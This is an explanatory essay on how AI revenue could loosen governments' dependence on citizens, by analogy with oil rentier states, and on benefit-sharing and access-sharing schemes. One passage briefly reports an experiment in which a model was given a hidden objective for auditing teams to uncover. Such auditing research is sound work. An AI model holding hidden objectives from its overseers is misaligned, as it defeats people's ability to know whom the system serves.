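### Governments that don't need their taxpayers

Oil can weaken democracy even without bribery. Political scientists call a country a "rentier state" if its government gets most of its income from outside the domestic economy, usually by selling oil or minerals abroad.

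Suppose half the taxpayers in a country refuse to pay until the government holds elections. If the government gets its whole budget from taxes, it loses half its money and has to negotiate. If it gets 90 per cent from oil, it loses only 5 per cent and can ignore them. It can also use oil money to buy the loyalty of the army and leading families. And people who pay little tax have less reason to ask what the government does with the money.

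Laura Paler tested this last effect in Indonesia in 2013, in an experiment with 1,863 people. The experiment led some of them to see the local budget as their own taxes and others to see it as a windfall. The tax group was keener to monitor the government. But when people in the windfall group learned how officials were spending the money, they cared about its misuse as much as the tax group did.

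The historical case for this bargain is that governments gave people rights and services because they depended on those people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) follows the sociologist Charles Tilly in arguing that European states became more responsive to their people because they relied on them for taxes, labour and military service. It adds that even authoritarian governments, such as those of South Korea and Taiwan, educated their people for the same reason, and that both countries became democracies within about two generations.

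### Does oil prevent democracy?

In a 2001 study, the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil and mineral exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for income and being in the Middle East. He found some support for the tax explanation. He also found some support for the ideas that oil-rich governments spend more on repression and that oil wealth doesn't move people into the kinds of work and education that usually lead them to demand a say in government.

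Comparing countries this way has a weakness, since Saudi Arabia might have been a monarchy even without oil. Kevin Tsui therefore studied what happened after countries discovered oil. He estimated in 2011 that a find of 100 billion barrels, roughly Iraq's original endowment, left a country's democracy score almost 20 percentage points below its previous trend after three decades.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo came to the opposite conclusion in the same year. They followed individual countries over time, some from as early as 1800, and found that growing dependence on resources did not make them less democratic. In many versions of the analysis, resources seemed to help democracy slightly.

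Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that studying such a long period hid a change in who received the oil money. Before the 1970s, foreign companies kept most of the profit from oil in poor countries. Then governments nationalised their oil industries and began collecting the money themselves. In Haber and Menaldo's own data for the years since about 1980, oil did appear to keep dictatorships in power. This explanation came after the first result had failed to hold over the longer period, so it deserves some suspicion. But it fits the theory well, because oil can free a ruler from depending on taxes only if the ruler gets the money.

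Oil can support democracy as well as autocracy. Thad Dunning argued in *Crude Democracy* (2008) that in very unequal countries, oil money can make rich people less afraid of elections, because a government with oil can help the poor without taxing the rich. Venezuela, one of his cases, was an oil-funded democracy for about four decades before it became an oil-funded autocracy. Halvor Mehlum, Karl Moene and Ragnar Torvik found in 2006 that resources harmed economic growth mainly in countries where weak institutions made it easier to grab wealth than to produce it.

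Judging by these studies together, oil seems to have helped many autocrats survive since the 1970s, but it doesn't reliably destroy democracies.

### Norway and Botswana

Norway was already a democracy when drillers struck oil at the Ekofisk field in 1969. Its constitution dates from 1814, and all adults had the vote by 1913. It had independent courts, a professional civil service and a tax system that reached nearly everyone. Parliament decided early that the oil belonged to the nation, and the state now takes 78 per cent of oil companies' profits. Norway also kept its other taxes, which are among the highest in the world, so the government has continued to depend on its taxpayers.

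Botswana had almost none of these advantages when it became independent in 1966. It was one of the poorest countries in the world, with 12 kilometres of paved road and 22 university graduates. Prospectors found a huge diamond deposit the next year. Yet Botswana's income per person grew by 7.7 per cent a year between 1965 and 1998, faster than in any other country, and it has held regular elections since independence.

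The economists Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson attribute this in *An African Success Story* (2003) to conditions that existed before diamonds were discovered. Tswana chiefs had long consulted their people in a public assembly, the kgotla, where commoners could criticise them. British rule had been too light to destroy this custom. The politicians who took over at independence also owned many cattle and wanted secure property and working export markets, so they had their own reasons to build a competent state.

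The timing of decisions mattered too. Seretse Khama, Botswana's first president, was heir to the chieftaincy of the largest Tswana group, whose land held the first big deposit. His government transferred mineral rights from the tribes to the state before anyone knew how much the diamonds were worth. If it had waited, a few people would have had a fortune at stake and might have resisted the transfer.

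Botswana is a less clear success than Norway. One party won every election for 58 years, and it is hard to know how much diamond money helped it. The government also drove San hunter-gatherers out of the Central Kalahari Game Reserve, which the High Court ruled unlawful in 2006. The government denied any connection to diamonds. But in 2024, with diamond sales slumping, voters removed the ruling party and the president handed over power peacefully.

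Both countries had ways to hold leaders accountable before the money arrived, but two successes can't prove this is enough. Researchers who choose successful countries and then search their past for a cause will usually find one. Venezuela's democracy broke down after forty years. The timing still seems important, because people with little to lose will accept rules they would fight once they were rich.

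### From oil to AI

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine apply the rentier idea to AI in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). They argue that if machines can do the work of companies and governments, these institutions will invest in machines and lose the incentive to invest in people. They expect companies to stop hiring junior staff first, then automate upwards until even executives are replaceable. A government living on AI revenue would be in the same position as an oil monarchy.

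Oil gives a ruler other income but doesn't by itself make education a losing investment for the government, whereas AI could. Suppose a government spends $10 billion on schools, and the pupils later earn $40 billion more as a result. At a tax rate of 30 per cent, the government gets back $12 billion, so even a ruler who cares only about revenue would build the schools. If AI does most skilled work and the same schooling adds only $20 billion to earnings, the government gets back $6 billion, and that ruler would spend the money on chips instead.

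Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower and broader process that can happen without anyone acting maliciously. Companies replace workers because their competitors do, and governments automate their armies and offices to keep up with other governments. Even if each AI does exactly what its operators ask, laws become too complicated to follow without an AI, and protests no longer threaten the economy because it no longer depends on the protesters' work. The state may also be able to predict and disperse those protests.

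They also warn that redistribution could deepen the dependence. People who live on payments from the state no longer have leverage over it as taxpayers, and the payments give it leverage over them. Taxing AI companies to support everyone might keep people fed while making them easier to control.

The Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho goes further in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), exploring a scenario he presents as extreme and unlikely. Elites who no longer need workers would have reason to undo public education and little reason to support a basic income. Workers would lose the power to strike, while AI companies could carry out the equivalent of a national strike by cutting a country off from systems it relies on. Some of this requires a dominant company, but Carvalho thinks elites would stop depending on everyone else even if rivals could cheaply catch up with the leading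 AI developers.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios for assuming that technical progress continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose power. The criticism is fair, because if progress stalled when machines could do 90 per cent of the work, the people doing the other 10 per cent might have more leverage than ever.

### How far does the comparison hold?

Governments can tax oil easily because the deposits can't leave the country. AI profits are easier to move, since a company can run a copy of its model in another country or book its sales there. By Andersen and Ross's reasoning, this difference matters because the resource curse seems to appear only where the government collects the money. Most governments might collect little from AI and still need their taxpayers, while their economies shrank or came to rely on foreign suppliers. The larger danger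 for them would be a company that threatened to leave unless it got favourable laws, which is closer to state capture. The United States and China fit the oil comparison better because they have more control over their developers and have large data centres within their borders.

Governments may also have less rent to collect from AI than from oil. Oil that costs $10 a barrel to pump and sells for $70 yields a rent of $60 a barrel. If competition keeps AI margins as thin as Goldstein and Salib expect, governments would have to tax a broad class of owners, who would have their own lawyers and votes. Relying on these owners would be better than depending on a single firm, but it would do little for people who owned nothing.

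The history of oil states may also exaggerate the danger for democracies, where voters start out with power. Most oil autocracies were not established democracies before they had oil. Pensioners in rich countries show that people can keep their political rights after they stop being economically useful. They cost the state far more than they pay in, but governments treat them generously because they vote. However, pensioners' children still staff the offices and the army, and people in an automated economy might not have that help.

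Being needed economically doesn't guarantee political power. Foreigners make up nearly nine-tenths of Qatar's population and do most of its work, but they have no vote. The theory that governments share power with those they depend on leaves out organisation and law. Workers elsewhere won rights partly because they could strike and form parties, but Qatar can deport foreign workers who try. So people with firmly established rights could keep political power even if they lost their economic leverage, but full employment wouldn't be enough to protect people who lack those rights.

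The comparison with oil is too reassuring in one respect, because a monarch who relies on oil money instead of taxes still needs human soldiers and police, who can change sides. In 1979 the Shah of Iran had plenty of oil revenue and one of the region's strongest armies, but oil workers went on strike, soldiers deserted, and the army finally declared itself neutral. A ruler with automated oil fields and an automated army would not have faced strikes or desertions.

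AI could also make governments easier to oversee. Software could compare every public contract with similar ones and flag a locomotive order whose price had jumped by 40 per cent. Paler's experiment suggests that such information might partly make up for the lost habit of paying taxes, since people who knew where the money went cared about it. But executives at Transnet already knew about the price, and some of them had arranged it, so an AI auditor would have needed to report to somebody like the Public Protector, who could publish the results without Transnet's permission.

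## Would schemes to share the money work and last?

Botswana settled who owned its diamonds before anyone knew what they were worth, when few people had a fortune to defend. Benefit-sharing means passing part of AI's gains to people who don't own or run the systems. Several proposals for it seek the same advantage by getting developers or governments to commit early. Each has to specify who pays, what triggers the payment, who receives it and who can cancel it.

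| Scheme | Who pays | Trigger | Who receives | Who can cancel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause (proposed) | Developers that sign | Yearly profits above 0.1% of world output | A fund, possibly for people worldwide | The developer and the fund, if both agree |
| OpenAI's profit cap (2019–2025) | Its investors | Returns above a fixed multiple of their money | OpenAI's non-profit | OpenAI, unless state officials object |
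| Alaska's dividend | Oil companies, through royalties | A yearly vote of the legislature | State residents | The legislature or the governor |
| Sanders bill (proposed) | AI companies, in new shares | AI sales above $200 million a year | Americans | Congress |
| Tax on profits, capital or computing | Companies or owners | Earning, owning or using the thing taxed | Whoever the legislature chooses | The next legislature |

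### A promise about extreme profits

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposed that AI developers sign a binding contract to give away part of their profits if those profits reach a scale no company has ever achieved. As with a progressive income tax, the rate rises with each slice of profit, but the brackets are set as percentages of world output. The brackets below are the paper's example. The last column applies them to a company whose profits equal 2 per cent of world output, assuming that output is $100 trillion.

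| Slice of profits, as a share of world output | Rate | Owed on profits of $2 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| First 0.1% | 0% | Nothing on the first $100 billion |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $9 billion on the next $900 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $200 billion on the last $1 trillion |
| Above 10% | 50% | Not reached |

The company would owe $209 billion, which is 0.209 per cent of world output and a little over a tenth of its profits.

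The clause would collect almost nothing from smaller profits. Anthropic's adjusted operating profit is about $7 billion a year at its third-quarter rate, far below the first threshold. Even the four giant companies that Goldstein and Salib imagine would owe nothing, because each one's profit of $100 billion is only about 0.015 per cent of world output in that scenario. The clause suits a world with one or two enormous monopolists. If competition keeps margins thin and the gains go to people who own chips, land and robots, the clause collects nothing from the developers.

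No AI developer has publicly adopted the clause, although O'Keefe and colleagues estimated that signing would cost little. They imagined a company in 2019 with a 1 per cent chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060, in which case it would owe $488 billion a year. At a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, the promise would cost about $650 million, roughly one and a half times what the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. Signing gets more expensive as the windfall gets closer. If a company today saw a 20 per cent chance of owing the same yearly sum from 2036, signing would cost it about $340 billion.

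The low expected cost also matters in law. Courts in Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, expect corporate gifts to be reasonable. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a judge would look at the clause's expected cost when the company signed it. They compare the clause to share options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005. The options eventually brought him over $5 billion, but the whole company was worth only $100 million earlier that year. Directors who waited to sign until a windfall looked likely would find the clause harder to defend.

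A company that signed the clause could try to avoid paying by moving profits to a subsidiary or selling its AI to a company that hadn't signed. A careful contract can count subsidiaries' profits, and the clause would count the proceeds of a sale as profits. The clause would be less effective if researchers left to found a company that had never signed, and O'Keefe and colleagues accept that other loopholes probably remain.

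Developers might still gain by signing a windfall clause together. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) models a race in which firms feel pressure to release a powerful system before it is safe. In the model, firms benefit from joining the clause in a wide range of cases, and they join more often when the race is more dangerous. They rarely want to withdraw after learning how capable their rivals are. But a firm that had already won the race would have much less reason to care about its rivals' promises.

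### What happened to OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI came closest to adopting something like the Windfall Clause. In 2019 it set up a company whose first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in. Anything beyond the cap belonged to OpenAI's non-profit parent.

OpenAI later planned to remove both the cap and the non-profit's control. Critics asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene, and in May 2025 the non-profit's chairman announced that the non-profit would keep control, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Company Structure and Mandate* (2026). OpenAI still removed the cap, and since October 2025 investors have held ordinary shares with no limit on returns, while the non-profit has held a 26 per cent stake.

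The table compares the two arrangements in a simplified case where investors put in $10 billion and all have the 100-fold cap, so together they can receive at most $1 trillion.

| Total paid to owners over the company's life | Non-profit's part under the cap | Non-profit's part with 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
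| $20 trillion | $19 trillion | $5.2 trillion |

The foundation does better with shares if OpenAI is moderately successful, but much worse in the extreme case the cap was meant for. It will receive extra shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, which would recover some of the difference, but new share issues could dilute its 26 per cent stake.

OpenAI explained in December 2024 that investors putting in large sums wanted conventional shares. The company was still losing money when it dropped the cap, so the promise failed long before it would have required anyone to give up any money.

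### Alaska's dividend

Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth since 1982. Voters amended the state constitution in 1976 to put at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties into a permanent investment fund. The constitution stops politicians from spending the fund's principal, but it doesn't guarantee a dividend.

That gap mattered in 2016, when the governor vetoed about half of the money for the dividend. The state's supreme court upheld the veto the following year. Since 2018 the legislature has drawn about 5 per cent of the fund's value a year to pay for both dividends and public services, so a bigger cheque leaves less for services such as schools. The cheque was $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025, a fall of 70 per cent over three years in which the fund held its value.

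An AI fund would need to be huge to support people who had lost their jobs. Suppose it owned 10 per cent of firms worth $20 trillion and paid out 4 per cent of its value each year. Its $2 trillion of shares would provide $80 billion a year, or about $235 for each of 340 million Americans. Paying everyone $1,000 a month would cost about $4.1 trillion a year. At the same payout rate, the fund would need assets of $102 trillion, roughly what the world produces in a year.

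### Half of every AI company

U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a public fund to own a much larger stake in AI companies. He introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in June 2026, and Congress has not passed it. The bill would tax companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI chips, advanced robots or large AI models. They would pay the tax in newly issued shares. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the fund, which would then own half the company.

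McNeal (2026), in *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands*, reports an estimate that the fund would be worth about $7 trillion, enough to pay each person $1,000 in the first year. But the bill only authorises Congress to spend 5 per cent of the fund's value each year, and Congress would still have to vote for the money. The fund would also support housing and other public needs (Roll Call, *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026), so the cheques would compete with the fund's other uses, as they do in Alaska.

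The fund could also run short of cash. The bill bars payouts that would require the fund to sell shares, but most of the value of AI companies lies in profits they have not yet made. Half of Anthropic is worth roughly $750 billion, so an annual payout of 5 per cent of that stake would be $37.5 billion. If Anthropic paid out all of its current operating profit, the fund would receive less than $4 billion. Until profits were far larger, the government would have to sell shares after all, borrow, or pay smaller dividends.

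Economists on the left and right warn that a government already in deficit would have to borrow to create a wealth fund, the British magazine Prospect reports. This is a good objection to buying shares, but the Sanders bill would take them without paying. Companies might therefore challenge the bill as unconstitutional, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026).

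The fund would also have power over the companies. The president would appoint seven commissioners from lists drawn up by congressional leaders, and they would vote the fund's shares and choose directors. They would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition and the environment as well as the fund's solvency. *An End to AI Competition?*, from the free-market American Action Forum, argues that putting the government in the boardroom would create perverse incentives. An owner of half of every competitor, for instance, gains little when one takes customers from another. The bill forbids the commission from using its votes to coordinate rivals, but Congress would still have more money to spend if AI companies charged higher prices, which could make it less willing to break up a monopoly.

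Developers have made vaguer proposals. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) includes a national Public Wealth Fund, partly seeded by AI companies, that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. It would invest in both AI developers and other businesses, so its value wouldn't depend on predicting which developer will succeed. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that shared equity, wealth funds or a basic income might be necessary if AI causes unprecedented unemployment, but that the company is less certain what to do in that case. The Sanders bill lists Anthropic as a supporter of a wealth fund. That seems to overstate Anthropic's support, because its page of collected policy ideas says the ideas don't necessarily represent its own positions.

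Members of the Trump administration have discussed public stakes too. eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom* describes one idea for putting AI shares into "Trump Accounts", the government's investment accounts for children, and another for a sovereign wealth fund. Fortune (2026) reported that President Trump said "the public will become very rich" if companies gave something back. By July the White House had published no details, so nobody could calculate how much the public would gain.

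### Taxing profits, computing and capital

A tax doesn't need developers' consent, though some of their leaders say they would accept one. Fortune reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei has suggested funding a basic income with taxes on "relevant companies" or on capital gains. Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026) quotes him warning fellow billionaires that if they oppose a good version of such taxes, they will get "a bad version designed by a mob".

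A tax on AI companies' profits could raise little. In Goldstein and Salib's scenario, a 50 per cent tax on all four companies would raise $200 billion, or about $24 a year for each person alive today. A more concentrated market would have more profit to tax, but it might arrive too late. Jackson and Kanik find that when a monopolist first sells AI, its profits grow more slowly than the losses of the workers it replaces. In the simulation described earlier, those workers have lost 15 units of pay and the monopolist earns 12, so even a 100 per cent tax on its profits would not cover their losses. A tax on the people who build AI, who have gained 22, could cover the rest. Later, as AI improves further, the monopolist's profits alone would be enough.

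A tax on computing would be easier to collect, because data centres are hard to hide, but customers would pay most of it. In the earlier pricing example, each unit of AI work costs $20 in computing, and competition from a follower's version keeps the leader's price at $35. A tax of $5 per unit raises both developers' costs, so the leader can charge $40 and sells 60 units instead of 65. The government collects $300, buyers lose $312.50 and the leader loses $75. A 31 per cent tax on the leader's profit would raise the same $300 without changing the price, at least until the tax discouraged the next round of research.

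If AI spreads income from capital across the whole economy, governments would have to tax capital owners in general. Trammell and Patel think full automation would make this easier because people would no longer need high pay to encourage them to work, but harder because owners could move their capital much faster. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, and one raises its tax, so the investor puts all new money into the other. The low-tax country would have twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax one after about a decade at a 5 per cent return, but in less than a year at a 100 per cent return. Robot factories also wouldn't need local workers, so they could go almost anywhere, perhaps even into international waters or space.

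A country that introduced a tax on its own could therefore lose much of what it meant to tax. Trammell and Patel warn that the low-tax country might grow too powerful for others to punish. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum corporate tax of 15 per cent, but in January 2026 they agreed to exempt American companies, which include the most valuable AI companies, from its main rules.

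Some taxes are harder to escape. Land can't move, but natural resources earn only about 5 per cent of world income, which limits what a tax on them could raise. A flat tax on consumption is collected where people spend, so moving a factory doesn't avoid it. It also doesn't discourage saving, though it would let the largest fortunes keep growing. Trammell and Patel favour heavier taxes on large inheritances, which should discourage saving less because most people care more about what they can spend than about what they leave behind. A country can also tax residents on everything they own anywhere in the world, which helps rich countries where the owners live but not countries whose people own very little.

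### Who should get the money, and in what form?

A universal basic income pays everybody the same amount. A negative income tax costs less because it shrinks as a person's other income grows. With a floor of $12,000 and a withdrawal rate of 50 per cent, someone who earns y dollars receives

12,000 − 0.5y

A person with no earnings gets $12,000, a person who earns $10,000 gets $7,000, and the payments stop at $24,000.

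Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, said on Patel's podcast that a negative income tax would protect people as soon as it became law. Giving everyone shares, an idea called universal basic capital, might take years to provide a useful income. Somebody would also have to choose the shares, and people who received only Anthropic stock would be in trouble if a robotics company ended up with most of the profits. On the same podcast, Trammell suggested that the government could use a broad tax to buy shares and hand them out, which would be fairer than seizing part of a company that happens to be famous.

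Nearly all the American proposals would pay only Americans, who are about 4 per cent of the world's people. In a shorter paper on the Windfall Clause, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) concede that taxation might be better overall, but say a main advantage of their proposal is that it could pay people in any country. Poor countries could also buy shares in AI companies, and Trammell thinks they should start now. But they have little to invest. Buying $1,000 of shares for each Nigerian would cost most of the country's yearly output, and at a 4 per cent payout each person would receive $40 a year.

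### Who would enforce the promise?

All of these schemes have a commitment problem. Developers have good reasons to promise to share their profits while they need customers, staff, building permits and political goodwill, but the largest payments would come due when they might no longer need any of these. Suppose a developer promises a fifth of its profits. If it makes $10 billion in profit, keeping the promise costs $2 billion, and breaking it might well cost more in lost business and new regulation. If it makes $2 trillion, keeping the promise costs $400 billion, and breaking it might cost very little if governments have come to depend on the developer's AI.

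Fear of nationalisation can lead companies to share their profits. Union Minière, a mining company in the Belgian Congo, made enormous profits from uranium for the first atomic bombs. O'Keefe and colleagues recount that in 1946, worried about criticism and nationalisation, it offered the colonial government a cheque worth $22 million to $109 million in 2015 money. The governor declined because accepting would have drawn attention to the company's profits. A company that no government dared to nationalise would have less reason to make such an offer.

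A contract such as the Windfall Clause lets the recipient sue if the developer doesn't pay. This makes it much better than a public promise, but a developer that refuses to pay keeps the money until a court orders payment. The two parties can also agree to change the terms, so a developer that gained influence over the recipient fund's managers could get them to reduce what it owes.

If shares are transferred in advance, the fund already owns its part of the company, and the developer must act to take it back, such as by issuing masses of new shares to insiders or moving the best technology to another company. If a fund owns 10 per cent and the company doubles its shares by giving new ones to its founders, the fund is left with 5 per cent. The Sanders bill guards against this dilution by making companies match every later share issue with an equal number for the fund. O'Keefe and colleagues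 mention a milder version, in which a charity holds bonds that turn into shares only if the company makes windfall profits. That would be easier for a developer to accept now, but it brings back the risk of a dispute when payment is due.

If individuals owned the shares, a later government would find them harder to confiscate, because it would have to take property from millions of people. But people could still lose their shares by selling them. In the early 1990s Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many of them needed cash and sold their vouchers cheaply, and a small number of owners ended up with much of the country's industry. A ban on selling would prevent this, but it would also leave people unable to use their wealth in an emergency.

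A constitutional rule is the hardest kind to repeal, but it protects only what it covers. Alaska's constitution protected the fund but not the dividend, so politicians were able to cut the dividend. An amendment to the US Constitution needs the approval of three-quarters of the states, so one guaranteeing AI dividends would be very hard to pass.

Early share transfers with protection against dilution seem the most durable of the three schemes, because they don't depend on the winner being willing to pay later. But they still need courts that can enforce property rights against the company. None of the three would bind an owner who had already taken control of the state.

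### Would sharing reduce investment?

Investors put up less money if they expect to keep less of the return. Suppose a project returns 20 per cent a year before tax. A 25 per cent corporate tax leaves 15 per cent. If the company also owes 20 per cent of its profits under the Windfall Clause and can't deduct the payment from its taxes, 11 per cent remains. At the 50 per cent rate, only 5 per cent remains, which is too little for many companies to take the risk.

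O'Keefe and colleagues reply that the high rates apply only to companies that are already extraordinarily successful. Much of such a company's profit may be rent, and taking part of that shouldn't stop it from investing. But rent is hard to tell from a reward for risk. An investor who puts $1 billion into a start-up with a 1 per cent chance of a 200-fold return can expect $2 billion on average. A cap at 100 times the investment cuts this to $1 billion, so the investor no longer expects any gain. That helps to explain why OpenAI's investors wanted the cap removed.

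The Sanders bill's protection against dilution creates a similar problem. Suppose a company that has already given the fund half its shares wants to raise $10 billion from new investors. It must issue as many free shares to the fund as it sells, so half the value of whatever it builds goes to the fund. The existing private owners lose money unless the project is worth at least $20 billion. A company could avoid this by borrowing or by investing its own profits, since the fund would then share the cost as well as the gain. But young companies usually have no profits to invest.

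Less investment in AI might be a benefit if developers are racing ahead of safety, as Bova and colleagues assume. But the scheme would have to cover all the serious competitors, or money would move to developers that shared nothing.

### Income without power

Kulveit and colleagues feared that redistribution would leave people dependent on the state. Imas worries about this even in a democracy. Most people can now earn a living whichever party is in office, but he told Patel that once their labour has little value, "it really matters who's in power".

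Trammell and Patel propose redistributing capital itself. If the state owned all the machines and sent everyone an equal cheque, incomes would be equal but officials would have all the control. Millions of separate owners would be harder to dominate. However, owning shares doesn't always give people influence over a company. At Anthropic, the founders' special share decides the general vote, so if every American received some of the company's ordinary shares, they would get dividends but couldn't replace any directors.

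Pooling the shares in a public fund can solve this, especially if the fund also receives special voting shares, as the Sanders bill seems to require. Seven commissioners would then hold the power. The bill would let the president remove them only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct, but the Supreme Court has narrowed such protections in recent years. A president who gained control of the commission could use the public's stake to influence every large AI company at once.

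People could also bargain while they still have leverage. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, propose that writers, researchers and others whose work trains AI negotiate as groups over payment and permitted uses. These groups could refuse to supply new material, which gives them more leverage than people who are just waiting to be paid. But developers already rely less on human writing, so the groups should negotiate soon and ask for shares rather than yearly fees.

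Recipients can also defend their payments by voting. Alaska's dividend created a large group of people who wanted it to continue, and in 2018 they elected a governor who had promised to restore the full amount. The legislature mostly kept paying less because it needed the money for other things.

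## Would wider access spread power as well as money?

Alaska's dividend gives residents some of the oil money, but it doesn't let them decide what the oil companies do. A dividend from AI would have the same limit. If the developer kept its best system for itself, people couldn't use their dividend to buy access to it. Some proposals therefore aim to share access to the AI as well as the income from it.

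Access can mean using a system, inspecting it or directing it. The table compares these kinds of access with receiving a payment, using the example of a newspaper investigating how its government uses AI.

| What the newspaper has | What it can do | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| A payment | Hire reporters and buy any service on sale | Refuse to sell its best system |
| Use of the system | Search a million public contracts for signs of fraud | Read the newspaper's questions, alter the answers or cut it off |
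| A right to inspect the system | Look for hidden loyalties and see who else uses it | Ignore the findings, unless a court or regulator acts |
| A vote on the system's use | Help to block a project | Outvote the newspaper |

Using a system may not reveal whom it serves. Davidson and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective and asked several teams to find it. A team that could only question the model failed, while teams that could also examine its training data succeeded.

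Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* that everyone in the world has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology. They treat this claim as separate from a right to help govern that technology, though they think people probably have that right too.

One of Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's examples is the obstetric forceps, which the Chamberlens, a family of surgeons in London, invented in the early 1600s. The family kept the forceps secret for more than three generations, hiding them under surgical drapes during operations. A Flemish surgeon who had invented a similar device published the details in 1723, and within a decade forceps were standard practice. Volvo did the opposite in 1959, when it let every carmaker use its new three-point seat belt for free. They cite estimates that the design has saved 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United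 States alone.

Other carmakers could keep using Volvo's seat belt design whatever Volvo did next. A customer who uses an AI over the internet depends on the developer every day, so use alone gives the customer much less independence than those carmakers had.

### Selling outsiders what the company uses itself

Cotra proposes that governments make AI companies sell any model they use internally to anyone who wants to buy it. A chief executive could still ask the model for a plan to outmanoeuvre a regulator, but the regulator could ask the same model what the company was likely to try. Rival companies and journalists could use it too. A third party would have to check that the company had no better model in reserve.

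The law would also have to control the price and how much access the developer sells. Otherwise, a developer could offer its best model at $1 million a question. Making it charge its own research department the same price wouldn't help, because that money would never leave the company. The developer could also run a million copies for its own research and sell time on only another thousand. It would then obey the rule while keeping 99.9 per cent of the system's work for itself.

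Developers change their internal models constantly, so the law would have to define when a new version counts as a new model. If research were running ten times faster than normal, even a two-week delay before each sale would give the company a lead equal to about five months of progress at the normal pace.

Cotra's rule is hardest to apply to a model that is too dangerous to sell to everyone. In spring 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos to the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Only Anthropic's staff and a limited group of outside organisations could use it. Under Cotra's rule, the company would have had to sell Mythos to anyone or stop using it. Stopping would have removed Anthropic's private advantage, but it would also have kept staff from using the model to fix the flaws. An exception for defensive work would let them continue,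 but a developer could then describe a lot of its research as defensive.

### Models that people can keep

Downloadable models compete with the leading developers' models on price, and they also let users keep their own copy. A hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patients' records to anyone, and the developer can't change that copy or switch it off later.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence advised in November 2026 that the most capable models are not the only route to AI capacity, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026). It said countries, too, could adapt open models at modest cost, using rented computing and carefully chosen local data. The panel thought local data was the most reusable part of this work but currently received the least investment.

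This is good advice for a country that wants a medical assistant in its own language. It does less to protect that country from a company with a much better system, because downloadable models are several months behind the frontier. A country that rents computing power still depends on whoever owns the chips.

A developer can't take back a model that people have already downloaded. If the developer discovers that the model can help someone make a weapon, it can cut off its online customers, but the downloaded copies will keep working. Safety training offers little protection because it is easy to remove.

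### Public computers and shares of computing time

Governments can also provide the computers. Canada plans to spend up to C$2 billion on AI computing over five years, including up to C$300 million to help smaller companies pay for it. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes the programme as a way to support Canadian science and keep the resulting patents and profits in the country. That is about 0.2 per cent of what the five largest American technology companies were expected to invest in 2026 alone, so the programme can support many research projects but can't match frontier spending.

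A public data centre gives power to whoever runs it. If a ministry decides which researchers may use the machines, it can refuse those who investigate the ministry. An independent body could allocate computing time instead, as scientific committees do at large telescopes.

Another option is to give people a right to a share of the developers' computing. Sam Altman suggested on a podcast in 2024 that everyone might one day receive a slice of a powerful model's computing, which they could use, resell or donate. If a developer had a million chips and the law reserved a tenth of them for the public, dividing that time equally among 340 million Americans would give each person about 25 seconds a day on one chip.

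Twenty-five seconds might be enough to answer some everyday questions, but not to investigate a government. If a million people pooled their time, for example through a trade union, they would have nearly 300 chips running day and night, while the developer would still have 900,000. If people could sell their time for cash, many probably would, and the developer might buy it back, much as a few owners bought up Russia's privatisation vouchers.

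The public's share would also run on the developer's machines, so the developer might be able to read the union's questions. The union could avoid this by using a public data centre and a downloadable model, but its system would then be months older.

### What happened when Bell had to share its patents

A government could instead force a developer to license its technology. The best evidence on forced licensing comes from the Bell System, the American telephone monopoly. Bell's telephone companies bought all their equipment from Bell's own manufacturer, Western Electric, and in 1949 the US government sued to separate them. The case ended in January 1956 with a consent decree, a court-enforced settlement. Bell kept Western Electric, but it had to license all its existing patents free of charge and stay out of every industry except telecommunications.

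This opened 7,820 patents, 1.3 per cent of American patents then in force. They included many from Bell Labs, where researchers had invented the transistor and the solar cell. Three large companies that already exchanged patents with Bell were not entitled to the free licences.

Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, used patent citations to measure how many later inventions built on Bell's. A new patent has to cite the earlier patents it builds on, even if they are free to use. The researchers matched 4,533 Bell patents from before the lawsuit with 70,180 patents from other owners that had the same year, field and number of citations up to 1949. Until 1954, other companies cited the two groups about equally often.

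| Citations per patent per year, from other companies | 1949–54 | 1955–60 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell patents | 0.179 | 0.135 | −0.044 |
| Matched patents | 0.183 | 0.119 | −0.064 |

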